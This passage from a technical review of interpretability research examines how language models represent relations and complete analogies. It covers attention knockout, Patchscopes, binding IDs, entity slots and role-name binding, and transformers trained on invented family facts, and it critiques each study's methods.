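Lv and colleagues therefore kept Merullo and colleagues' two steps and added the heads that connect them. They also measured the right answer's probability and found that the final layers lower it, perhaps because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. When they counteracted this in GPT-2 small, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. Merullo and colleagues had instead concluded that a model stops updating its answer once it has found it, because the answer stays at rank one.

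### What later work kept and changed

Later studies still treat the item and the relation as separate information that the model combines. According to the summary in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), information about the item collects at its last token, while attention carries information about the relation to later positions. Researchers can isolate the relation at the final position and transfer it to another prompt. But the same summary attributes recall to several mechanisms working together, so no single added vector accounts for all of it.

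The relation may also affect which heads read from the item. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that depend on the date and found that, in all four models, changing the relation in the prompt changed how strongly different heads attended to the item. Ablation showed that the heads most sensitive to the relation helped produce the right answer. This could explain how a model handles "author of" without a fixed sum, since different heads could extract a book's author and its main character from the same vector.

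Vector arithmetic has worked better in selected parts of the residual stream than in the whole of it. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing on word activations from Llama-2-7B. With the model's ordinary activations, the word nearest the result was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first passed the activations through the combined value and output matrices of 80 concept heads, which copy the meanings of words. For changes of form such as "code" to "coding", the heads that copy exact tokens worked better.

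The arithmetic failed for opposites because it would require possible − impossible to equal impossible − possible, which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Feucht and colleagues also did the arithmetic outside the model, so their result shows that these heads can extract vectors in which many relations are roughly parallel, but not that Llama adds and subtracts those vectors when it completes an analogy. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) explains theoretically when such sums would work, in a simplified setting where each word's vector combines a shared task component with one for the particular answer.

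The sequence of argument and answer isn't universal either. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for it in two-step problems, such as finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. In the film problem, the model could give the right year without any detectable sign of the director. It tended to skip the intermediate step when a single shift in the embeddings led roughly from the question to the answer (*r*² = 0.65 across tasks). A single vector shift can therefore stand in for two relations at once.

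### Choosing analogies that need the first pair

Most of these prompts name the relation or repeat a familiar question, so they show little about how a model infers a relation from one pair of words. Lee and colleagues tested this inference with about 50,000 analogies built from AnalogyKB, a database of word pairs that share a relation. They left out relations with several possible answers, such as "interested in", and relations whose answers change over time, such as "head of state".

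For each model, they then kept only the analogies for which it could supply both facts but failed when Jane Austen or the whole first pair was missing. Without the second condition, an experiment on the first pair could include many analogies that the model could complete without that pair.

Llama-2-13B correctly completed 47% of its 1,733 remaining analogies, Gemma-7B 43% of 1,753, and Qwen2.5-14B 57% of 2,600. Each model had its own small selection of analogies, so these percentages aren't ordinary accuracy scores. But they show that a model can know both facts and still often fail to connect them.

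The filters show that the model needs something from the first pair, but it might not need the relation. "Jane Austen" also suggests that the answer is a person's name, and Orwell may simply be the person the model associates most with *1984*. A stricter test would compare two relations whose answers are both people. "Persuasion is to Anne Elliot as 1984 is to" should produce Winston Smith, since both are main characters. A model that used the first pair only to tell that the answer is a person would give the same name for both prompts.

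### Following the sentence word by word

Lee and colleagues used attention knockout to test which words the final "to" needs to attend to. Blocking its attention to *Persuasion* had little effect, whether the model's original answer was right or wrong. Blocking attention to Jane Austen or *1984* disrupted the answer much more, mainly in the middle and upper layers. Jane Austen mattered in slightly earlier layers than *1984*. This order would make sense if the model first collects information about the relation and then uses it to retrieve the right fact about *1984*.

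The experiment blocked attention only from the final "to". *1984* could still attend to Jane Austen and carry information about the first pair, so some of the damage from blocking *1984* may come from losing that information rather than information about *1984* itself. A researcher could separate the two effects by also blocking *1984* from attending to Jane Austen.

In failed analogies, the word "as", which Lee and colleagues call the link, stood out because blocking it in the early and middle layers often changed the model's wrong answer. "As" has little meaning of its own here, but its vector can contain information from the first pair. Lee and colleagues suggest that the link either receives the wrong information or fails to pass on the right information.

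The contrast with successful analogies is less certain than it looks. A knockout in a successful analogy counted only if the model lost the right answer, while any change in the text counted in a failed one. Models also tend to be less confident in wrong answers, which makes those answers easier to change. The comparison within the failed analogies avoids these problems, and there too the model was much more sensitive to "as" than to *Persuasion*.

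Each knockout affected every head in a range of layers, so these results don't identify individual heads. One way to look for them would be to patch individual heads between the Jane Austen and Anne Elliot prompts, which share both books but differ in their relation.

### What the vectors contained

Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes to look for two kinds of information. Attributive information concerns the entity itself. They counted it as present if the model's description of a vector mentioned something related to that entity, based on 100 Wikipedia paragraphs. They counted relational information as present if the model could name the relation, such as "author of".

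Attributive information was equally easy to find in successful and failed analogies. It lasted until the middle or upper layers at both Jane Austen and *1984*, then declined sharply. Relational information was much less common in failed analogies. In successful ones, it lasted up to the upper layers at *1984*, longer than at Jane Austen. For the most part, the answer could be decoded only in the upper layers at the final "to". This suggests that a model that fails still represents the two entities well but often doesn't represent the relation between them.

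The new prompt for *1984* included "George Orwell", which made the test easier, just as the one for Jane Austen included *Persuasion*. The model got this help for both successful and failed analogies, but the gap between them could still partly reflect different mixes of relations in the two groups, if "author of" is both easier to complete and easier to name than other relations. Lee and colleagues don't report matching the groups by relation.

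The gap at "Jane Austen" has fewer possible explanations than the one at *1984*. These models attend only to earlier words, so the vector at "Jane Austen" is the same whichever book comes next. The gap there must therefore mean that failed analogies more often began with pairs from which the model didn't extract the relation well. The vector at *1984* can depend on both the pair and the query, so a missing relation there could also mean that the model failed to transfer it.

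### Two ways to repair a failed analogy

If a poor first pair causes the failure, a better one should help. Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair of each failed analogy with one from a successful analogy that had the same relation. For example, if a model failed on "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as Don Quixote is to" but succeeded on "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle as 1984 is to", the new prompt would be "The Sign of Four is to Arthur Conan Doyle as Don Quixote is to". This corrected about a third of the errors in the three relations they tried, "author of", "composer of" and "official language of".

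They then took the analogies that were still wrong and copied the vector of the second entity, Conan Doyle in this example, into the position of "as". This corrected roughly another quarter to two-fifths of the remaining errors. If *p*₁ is the share that the new pair corrects and *p*₂ is the share of the rest that the patch corrects, the total is

$$p = p_1 + (1 - p_1)\,p_2$$

For Llama, this is 0.323 + 0.677 × 0.259 = 0.498. The next table gives the figures for all three models. The patch's share of all errors can be calculated from the other columns. The total for Qwen differs by 0.1 points because of rounding.

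| Model | Corrected by new pair | Corrected by patch, of the rest | Corrected by patch, of all errors | Total corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 17.5% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 23.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 19.6% | 55.3% |

The figures for the patch are probably too high, because Lee and colleagues tried every combination of source and destination layers and reported the one with the largest gain. A model with 40 layers has 1,600 combinations, and the best of so many results is usually partly due to luck. They could have reduced this problem by choosing the layers on half of the analogies and measuring the gain on the other half. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, since the patch worked best in all three models when it went into the early layers at "as".

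It is also unclear why the patch works. The vector at "as" is exactly the same with the new pair as it was in the successful analogy, because the model can't look ahead, so the link contains no less information than when the model succeeded. The patch may give later words a second, stronger copy of that information, which a harder query might need. Or it may just push the model towards the right type of answer, such as a person or a language. Patching in an author from an unrelated pair would help distinguish these explanations, because that vector would suggest a person without containing the relation from a book to its author.

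### Is applying the relation the hard part?

Lee and colleagues conclude that applying a relation is often as much of a bottleneck as extracting it. The best evidence is the 62% to 68% of errors that remained after the first repair. In these cases, the model still failed even though it had learned the fact it needed and received a pair that had already led to a right answer elsewhere.

However, a pair that worked once may not have given the model a clear relation. If the other query was easy, a weak signal could have been enough. The same signal might then fail on *Don Quixote*, and we would attribute the failure to application even though better extraction would have prevented it. To check this, researchers could test each first pair with many queries and use only pairs that usually work. They would also need to measure how many errors disappear when the replacement pair comes from another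 failed analogy, since any change to the prompt will correct some answers by chance.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found a similar difficulty with questions that don't involve analogies. Llama 3 3B could often give a book's author and the author's year of birth when asked separately, but couldn't give the year from the title alone. Depending on the task, it failed on 20% to 100% of the two-step problems whose steps it could do separately. On four selected tasks, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 39% for the largest, and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. Current models may likewise have less trouble applying a relation than the three older ones that Lee and colleagues tested, although two-step questions are a different task.

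The comparison with people is less well supported. Lee and colleagues write that models struggle to apply a relation "unlike humans". They cite a 2017 study by Kubricht, Lu and Holyoak for the view that people mainly have trouble extracting the relation and can then map it to a new case fairly easily. But that study concerns spontaneous transfer, in which people have to notice that something they learned earlier is relevant to a new problem.

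A well-known example is the radiation problem, in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one experiment from *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, 42 of 80 people solved the problem without a hint. Of the other 38, only 12 solved it after a hint pointing them to the story. *Knowledge Representations*, a review of research on problem solving, also notes that a hint doesn't guarantee that people will apply an earlier solution to a new problem.

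The tasks are also too different to show that models and people fail at different steps. The participants had to turn a military plan into a medical treatment, while the models only had to recall an author's name, with the example pair a few words earlier in the same sentence. A fair comparison would give people the same four-term analogies, check that they knew both facts, and replace the first pair whenever they failed an analogy.

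## How are entities matched by the role they play?

In the Austen problem, the word order shows which items correspond, because each book comes before its author. The matches are harder to find in stories. In the pair that begins with a missed train, a model has to match missing the train with getting injured, and meeting the friend with the recovery, although the words have little in common. Lee and colleagues looked for signs of this matching inside three models. Most related research studies how models represent who plays which part within a single situation, which a model would need to do before it could match parts across situations.

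### Telling analogous stories from similar ones

Lee and colleagues used 360 questions, each with a source story, an analogous story and a distractor that shares nouns with the source. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the analogous story and the distractor, and counted it as correct only if the model chose the analogous story both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first option would score zero. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model in these experiments, got 55% right, Gemma-2-9B-it 61% and Llama-2-13b-chat 42%.

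The researchers also trained linear probes to distinguish analogous pairs from distractor pairs using a head's activation at the last token. In Qwen, accuracy on held-out pairs rose through the early and middle layers and averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. Those eleven layers contain hundreds of heads, and with an average that high, most of them almost certainly distinguish the two kinds of pair, so the probes locate the distinction at a depth in the model rather than in particular heads.

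The probes may have detected only the distractors' shared nouns. That could also explain the rise with depth, because the last token can reflect those nouns only after attention has brought information about them there.

### Counting mutual best matches

A probe treats the two stories as a whole. To examine how individual words match, Lee and colleagues devised the Mutual Alignment Score (MAS). At each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between every token's vector in the source story and every token's vector in a candidate story. Two tokens form a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token in the opposite story. For a source with *m* tokens and a candidate with *n*, the score is

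$$\mathrm{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

In one of their examples, "water" matches "air" and "house" matches "lungs". The table extends this to three words per story, with invented similarities:

| | air | windpipe | lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| pipes | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| house | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The value for "water" and "air" is 0.80, the highest in both the "water" row and the "air" column, so the two words are a mutual best match. "House" and "lungs" are too. The highest value in the row for "pipes" is also under "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "pipes" has no match. Two of three possible matches give a score of 2/3. If the distractor scored 1/3, the analogous story would be ahead by 1/3. Lee and colleagues plotted this difference for every layer.

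Because the matches must be mutual, they are one-to-one (apart from ties), as structural alignment requires. But the score doesn't depend on whether matched words have the same relations to other words. Here it doesn't match "pipes" with "windpipe", although both carry something to a destination. It also counts a match between "the" and "the" as much as one between "water" and "air". A noun that appears in both stories will often match itself, whatever its role.

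When Qwen answered correctly, the analogous story consistently scored higher than the distractor, even though the distractor shares more nouns with the source. The gap was largest in the middle layers. When Qwen answered incorrectly, the distractor scored higher in most layers, and the analogous story was only slightly ahead in the middle ones. The incorrect group is mixed because it includes questions on which Qwen chose the right story in one order but not in the other.

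This evidence is correlational because Lee and colleagues didn't change the alignment to see whether the answer changed. Some analogous stories may be closer in meaning to their source, which would raise the score and also make the question easier. The model might not even be comparing the stories. If their vectors matched equally well when the model processed each story in a separate prompt, the score would reflect ordinary word meanings. A causal test would alter one candidate's vectors to remove its mutual matches and check whether the model then favoured the other candidate.

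### Marking what belongs together

To match entities by role, a model needs a representation of the role that doesn't depend on which entity fills it. The marks for A and B come close to this in ABA patterns, but a described situation has several entities with different relations between them. Research began with the simpler problem of how models track which attributes belong to which entity. For example, if a prompt places Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France, to answer that he lives in Bangkok.

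Feng and Steinhardt call the abstract label that an entity shares with its attribute a binding ID. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, they proposed that the model adds one vector for the label to the entity and another to the attribute. For the *k*-th pair, with entity *e* and attribute *a*, the resulting vectors are

$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

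The *f* terms represent the entity and the attribute themselves, and the *b* terms represent the label.

If this is right, swapping the labels on France and Thailand should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second labels from 500 samples, then used it to swap the labels in LLaMA-30B. Accuracy on the original facts fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they also swapped the labels on the names, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

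The labels also work across subjects. In a version with three pairs, where guessing would score 33%, the model's own labels gave 88% accuracy. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and labels from short biographies gave 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model bound items together without such labels.

Moving the vectors to other positions in the text made little difference, so a label isn't simply a position. The label may still depend on the order of the pairs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a subspace that mainly encodes this order and found that changing activations in that subspace changed which items the model bound together.

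Binding IDs give Alice and France the same label because they belong to the same fact, but an analogy between the two facts has to match Alice with Bob and France with Thailand. The labels may help by keeping the facts separate, but they don't identify which items correspond.

The other ways of retrieving a bound item seem even less suited to matching entities by role. When the text contains "Ann loves pie" and the question is what Ann loves, a model can look for the clause's place in the list. According to *Mixing Mechanisms*, it can also look for the item bound to "Ann" or follow a pointer to "pie" itself. These last two methods point to particular words, so they couldn't carry over to a second situation with different people and food. However, place accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of lists of 20 clauses with three linked items each.

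### Two entities on one token

A relation involves at least two entities, so a model has to combine information about both somewhere. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether a single token can hold information about two entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying a trait such as honesty, and trained probes at the ends of sentences. The probes identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy.

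The researchers call these two kinds of information the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. Probe weights for the same traits in the two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so the slots occupy largely separate directions in the residual stream. The model therefore represents "this character is honest" differently from "the previous character is honest".

The prior-entity slot lets the model perform a form of induction that looks up a whole character instead of a token. Suppose a list contains "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." and the question is who came after Alice. The prior-entity slot at Bob's tokens represents Alice, so a head that searches this slot for Alice will attend to Bob.

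To test this, Bogdan and Lindsey wrote a second prompt that swapped Alice and Carol, so that David came after Alice. They copied the keys and values at Bob's and David's tokens from this prompt into the original, which moved the model's answer from Bob towards David. Copying only the keys had a larger effect than copying only the values, as we would expect if the slot helps determine where heads attend. They refer to entity-level induction heads, but they patched every layer at once, so the experiment didn't identify individual heads.

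The prior-entity slot also helps the model detect neighbours with opposite traits. When the researchers changed the slot on "cool" to represent Alice as uncool, the model became more likely to report a conflict between Alice and Bob. The change had this effect when they made it at the input to the MLPs, but not when they made it in the keys and values. A search limited to attention heads could therefore miss where a model compares two entities.

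The slot had no such effect on simpler questions. When the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, changing the information about Alice on Bob's tokens made almost no difference, although a probe could read it there. Changing whatever the story probes detected could also make almost no difference.

Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences in which one word belongs to two relations, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Given this sentence and another about drinks, Qwen3-32B was barely above chance at completing statements about who prepared or consumed what. Most of the models tested were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the combined sentences most consistently, but the study doesn't establish how. Results from the open models may therefore not hold for newer ones.

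### Exchanging the name and keeping the role

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested more directly whether models represent a role separately from the entity that fills it. They gave 11 models two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about one that follows from them, such as who Alice's granddaughter is. The prompts covered family trees, age comparisons and other kinds of relation. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relationships, even when the names were random three-letter strings.

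The model could store the first relationship in at least two ways. Under the attribute-tagging hypothesis, the vector at "Beth" contains a fact about her, "has mother Alice". Under the identity–structure binding hypothesis, the model represents the family's structure independently of the names and attaches "Beth" to a place in it.

The researchers tested these hypotheses with a "mosaic experiment", which combines activations from two contexts. The second context, "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona", has the same structure as the first but different names. They took the activations for the first context and replaced the vectors at the first "Beth", in all layers, with those at "Eve". They held this combination fixed while the model answered questions. If the vector contains a tag, the model should still treat Eve as Daisy's daughter. If it contains a name attached to a place,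 Eve should replace Beth as Alice's daughter.

The models treated Alice as Eve's mother. They also treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter, although the text about Carol mentioned only Beth. If only the name "Beth" had linked the two facts, the exchange would have broken that link. The second "Beth" must therefore already have had the same place in the structure as the first, and Eve took over that place. Qin and colleagues found similar patterns in every setting and every model that could do the task.

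They also found that name and place combine roughly by addition. For a name *n* in place *s*, the vector is

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{place}}(s)$$

Subtracting the vectors for one name in two places cancels the name and leaves the difference between the places. When the researchers added this difference to one person's vector in another family and subtracted it from a second person's, most models behaved as if the two people had swapped places. Binding IDs have the same additive form, but these vectors also determine which relationships the person takes part in.

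On this account, the model answers "Who is Beth's mother?" by using the name to find Beth's place, following the relationship to her mother's place, and looking up the name there. The first step needs names in the keys of an attention head, and the last step needs them in the values. To test this, Qin and colleagues removed name information from selected keys and values. The models still answered when names remained only in early keys and late values, but not when they remained only in early values and late keys.

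The researchers then edited a small set of late values to create a "false memory". The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but when asked for Beth's mother, it answered Daisy. If the model had stored the relationship as a single fact of the form "Alice is Beth's mother", the edit would have changed both answers or neither.

Another mosaic tested whether Carol's vector already contains the fact that she is Alice's granddaughter. In most cases it didn't, and the model combined the two relationships only when a question required it. There were exceptions, especially in family trees. If the same is true of stories, a model would have to connect the relations in them while comparing them, and those connections matter most in Gentner's theory.

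Eve could replace Beth only because the two have the same role in different families, so the models represent the kind of correspondence an analogy needs. However, the researchers supplied the match by choosing which vectors to exchange, so the models never had to infer from a description of both families that Eve corresponds to Beth.

The prompt also describes both families in the same order and wording, so Beth's place could mean "second person mentioned" rather than "middle generation". Qin and colleagues ruled out token position, but not the order in which people are first mentioned. A stricter test would describe the second family backwards, as "Fiona has mother Eve; Eve has mother Daisy", and replace Carol's vector with Fiona's. Fiona should become Beth's daughter if the places are roles, but her vector should carry Alice's place if they record the order of mention.

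### One relation with opposite effects

Even when a model represents a relation in the same way for different entities, that relation may not always shift the answer in the same direction. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) studied this in three small models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts stated facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and asked about one of the two people. By varying the two colours and the question, Shu isolated a part of the middle-layer vector that depends on whether the colours are the same or different.

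Between 82% and 94% of this component, depending on the model, was the same regardless of which person the question was about. A single direction estimated from some names also captured 80% to 89% of it for new names. When Shu removed the component from a prompt and substituted a direction learned from other names, the output was closer to normal than with a random or reversed direction. The relation therefore transfers to new entities and has some effect on the output.

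But the effect could reverse between prompts. Shu added the same vector at the same strength to Qwen's activations for two kinds of prompt. This strengthened the preference for the right person's colour when the possible answers were orange and purple, but weakened it when the prompt was worded differently and the possible answers were red and blue. In Llama, the intervention strengthened the preference for both kinds of prompt.

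A simplified calculation explains how this is possible. Suppose Lina is red and Niko is blue, and adding the vector changes the logit for "red" minus the logit for "blue" by κ. If the question is about Lina, a positive κ helps the right answer, and if it is about Niko, a positive κ hurts it. The average gain for the right answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\kappa_{\text{Lina}} - \kappa_{\text{Niko}})$$

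The vector contains nothing about which person the question concerns, so it affects the choice only when later layers respond to it differently for the two questions. If they respond in the same way, the gain is zero. A change in the prompt can reverse the difference in response. Different routes through the model can also have opposite effects. In a separate experiment on Llama, the effect through late attention layers alone was negative, while the effect through attention and MLPs together was positive and cancelled about half of it.

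The edits changed the preference by only a few thousandths of a logit, so they don't explain most of the model's choice. But they show that finding a shared relation isn't enough to predict its effect. If researchers found a direction for "these stories have the same structure", they would still have to test on several kinds of prompt whether it made the model choose the analogous story.

The relation signal also weakened when the facts expressed their categories in different words, falling from about half of the variation linked to the two attributes in both models to 6% in Qwen and 8% in Llama. Corresponding elements in an analogy usually have different names. Larger models may handle these differences better.

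### Has anyone found heads that map one situation onto another?

Only Lee and colleagues' story experiments test analogy itself, and they do not intervene on the model. The studies of binding IDs, slots, family structures and shared relations test components that an analogy would need, mostly within one description at a time. None of these studies has located heads that map the entities in one described situation onto those in another and confirmed the heads' role by intervening on them.

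Researchers have found such causal evidence for heads that work within a single situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching to identify four groups of heads that help a model keep track of objects as their situation changes. At the end of the prompt, one late group attends to the right object and raises its logit. The heads for ABA patterns match items across lines, but those lines don't describe situations.

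Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, transferred relational information from one context to another. Their prompts pair descriptions with the words they define, then give a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for the model to complete with "moon". In Llama-3.1 70B, the relations among such concepts stayed similar when the examples changed, and interventions showed that the model uses this structure. But the contexts are lists of definitions, and Xu and colleagues first learned the transformation between them from other concepts, so the model didn't have to find the correspondence itself, as in the family experiments.

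One could test this directly by describing two families in one prompt and asking the model who in the second corresponds to Beth in the first. In one version, Beth would be the mother in the middle generation, making the answer Eve, and in the other she would be the grandmother, making the answer Daisy. The prompt should list the second family's members in a different order from the first's, so that the model couldn't match people by order of mention.

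A researcher could then patch individual heads from the grandmother version into a prompt whose second family has new names. Patching a head that carries Beth's role should change the answer to the new family's grandmother, while patching one that carries the word "Daisy" would not. The search should also include MLPs, since the model in *Slot Machines* used them to compare neighbours.

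## How does a transformer learn an analogy between two sets of facts?

In the experiments on stories and families, the prompt contained the facts that the model had to compare. But a model can also learn about two families from separate texts during training and store all the facts in its weights. To find out how it could then match the members of one family with those of the other, researchers train small transformers on invented facts, so they know exactly what the model has and hasn't seen.

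### Two families and a mapping token

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, by Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, uses two sets of entities with the same relations. The families from the earlier experiments make a small version of the task, in which "~" means "has the counterpart":

```
relations (all in the training data)
Alice  daughter       Beth       Daisy  daughter       Eve
Alice  granddaughter  Carol      Daisy  granddaughter  Fiona
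Beth   daughter       Carol      Eve    daughter       Fiona
Beth   mother         Alice      Eve    mother         Daisy
Carol  mother         Beth       Fiona  mother         Eve
Carol  grandmother    Alice      Fiona  grandmother    Daisy

counterparts
Alice  ~  Daisy       in the training data
Carol  ~  Fiona       in the training data
Beth   ~  ?           held out
```

Each fact is a sequence of three tokens, and the model learns to predict the last one. No training example links Beth to Eve. The model can match them only because both have a mother and a daughter, while in the data Alice and Daisy have no mother and Carol and Fiona have no daughter.

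A person could also find Eve by elimination, since it is the only name left. Training works against this in the model, because every example with "~" raises the score of Daisy or Fiona and lowers the scores of all other words, including Eve.

Minegishi and colleagues call the mapping token a functor. In category theory, a branch of mathematics, a functor is a mapping between two structures that preserves the relations within them. If *F* maps each member of the first family to her counterpart, then

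$$r(F(x), F(y)) = r(x, y)$$

for any two members *x* and *y*. Since Beth is Alice's daughter, *F*(Beth) must be the daughter of *F*(Alice).

The training data also contains two-step facts such as "Alice daughter daughter Carol". The researchers hold some of these out too, but keep both steps of each one in the training data. This lets them compare analogy with composition, the ability to chain known facts.

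In the standard version of the task, each set has ten entities, and every ordered pair within a set gets a random label from a list of 10,000 relations. The model has one layer with a single attention head. The researchers hold out 10% of the two-step facts and 10% of the counterparts. These definitions give only ten counterpart facts, so the test of analogy is a single question, repeated in three training runs. The result is more reliable because a larger version with 100 entities also worked.

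### Alignment and addition

Minegishi and colleagues describe a mechanism with two parts. In the first, the embeddings of the two sets of entities form similar arrangements during training, so that the displacement from Beth to Eve is about the same as from Alice to Daisy.

The second part happens when the model reads "Beth ~". The attention head at "~" attends to "Beth" and adds information about her to the vector there, which already contains the embedding of "~". The result is roughly a sum:

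$$h_{\text{Beth}} + h_{\sim} \approx h_{\text{Eve}}$$

The model can learn the right vector for "~" from Alice and Carol, and the same vector works for Beth if the two families are aligned. Merullo and colleagues found a similar addition in pretrained models, where the addition can't be exact if several inputs share an answer. That problem doesn't arise here because every entity has its own counterpart.

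To follow the first part during training, the researchers measured the Dirichlet energy of the embeddings:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if entities *i* and *j* are counterparts and 0 otherwise, so the energy is the sum of the squared distances between counterparts. For the second part, they measured what they call parallelism, the cosine similarity between the displacement from source to target and the embedding of the mapping token:

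$$\cos(h'_t - h_s,\; h_{\sim})$$

The vector *h*′ₜ is the one the model uses to score the target as an output, which can differ from the target's embedding.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how the measures differ. Suppose Alice is at (0, 0), Beth at (2, 0) and Carol at (1, 2), "~" is (0, 1), and input and output vectors are the same. The table shows three possible arrangements of the second family.

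| Arrangement | Daisy | Eve | Fiona | Energy | Parallelism for Alice, Beth, Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | (2, 3) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 50 | 0.83, 0.71, −1 |
| Aligned | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 6 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Close but not aligned | (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (1, 3) | 6 | 0, −1, 1 |

In the untrained arrangement, the squared distances are 13, 8 and 4, which add up to 25. The energy is 50 because it counts each pair in both directions. In the aligned arrangement, every squared distance is 1, and adding "~" to Beth gives (2, 1), which is where Eve is. The third arrangement has the same low energy, but (2, 1) is now closer to Daisy than to Eve.

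Energy therefore measures how close counterparts are, while the addition requires the displacement to be the same for every pair. Energy also depends on vector length, since halving every vector divides it by four. Low energy is weak evidence for the mechanism unless parallelism is also high.

In the trained models, energy fell substantially before the models began to answer held-out questions correctly, and parallelism rose as their performance improved. Attention from "~" to the source entity tended to rise earlier. This rise in attention is weak evidence of analogy, however, because the input has only two tokens and the model has only one head. Information about Beth can reach the last position only through this attention, so a model that had memorised the counterparts would need it too.

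Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational. A stronger test would change the arrangement of the embeddings directly and check whether the model's answers change too.

### Memorisation, composition, analogy

The model acquired three abilities in a fixed order. It first learned the training facts, then learned to answer held-out two-step questions, and only later learned to draw analogies by finding held-out counterparts. In larger versions of the task, it acquired the first two abilities at the same time, but analogy still came later.

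Composition may come early because the model can use a shortcut to answer two-step questions without working out the entity in the middle. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 possible labels, almost every pair has its own label. The second label in a question therefore narrows the answer to one entity in each set, and the first entity shows which set is meant.

Such distinctive labels also help with analogy. If a label leads only from Beth to Carol in one family and from Eve to Fiona in the other, it is almost enough to identify Beth and Eve as counterparts. With only 100 labels, many pairs shared one, and the models never learned to find counterparts. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse relations to tell the entities' roles apart. This kind of alignment may be harder to learn from real text, where relations are much less distinctive and a word like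 "daughter" applies to countless pairs of people.

Other changes to the data and the training had very different effects on the two abilities:

| Change | Composition | Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of counterparts held out | little effect | not learned |
| Many relation facts removed | still learned | not learned |
| Weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | learned | learned sooner |
| Weight decay of 1 | learned | not learned |
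| Vectors of 64 dimensions | learned more slowly than in wider models | almost never learned |
| Vectors of 512 dimensions | learned sooner | learned less reliably than with 128 or 256 |

Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, which discourages memorisation. If memorising less were enough for the model to learn the analogy, strong weight decay shouldn't have prevented it.

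Deeper models also did worse at first, and a four-layer model showed hardly any alignment. But they did well with an adjusted learning rate, so depth wasn't the obstacle. The poor results of the widest models could have a similar cause. These experiments show that analogy is more sensitive to training conditions than composition is, but they don't show that large models are worse at analogy.

A model can also lose the ability. With 1,000 relations, the probability of the right counterpart rose and then declined as training continued, while energy increased. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the model fitted its training facts so closely that it disrupted the alignment. The ability and the alignment declined together, which is better evidence of a connection than their appearing together, because many things improve at once early in training.

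The task is tidier than most real analogies, because the two sets match perfectly and a special mapping token marks where the model must give the counterpart. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the relations in one set, accuracy fell steadily. In another version, they removed the mapping token and gave the model a sequence such as "Alice Beth Carol Daisy Eve", which it had to continue with "Fiona". Models still learned this version, but their accuracy levelled off at a lower point.

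### Looking for the same signs in Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues then gave a similar problem to two pretrained models, Gemma 2-2B and 9B. Since these models had never learned the invented facts, the prompt had to supply them. The researchers called the entities e1, e2 and so on, put angle brackets around each one, and gave two facts about each set:

| | Relation "a" | Relation "b" |
|---|---|---|
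| First set | e1 a e2 | e1 b e3 |
| Second set | e6 a e4 | e6 b e7 |

A comma followed the first fact in each set, and a full stop followed the second. The researchers then gave e6 as the counterpart of e1 and asked for the number of e3's counterpart. The answer is 7, because e3 is related to e1 as e7 is to e6. The numbers follow no regular pattern, so the model can't find the answer by adding three each time. Gemma 2-2B gave "7" a probability of 74%. But when the researchers removed the brackets and the letter "e" from the prompt, the probability fell to 9% and "6" became the most likely answer.

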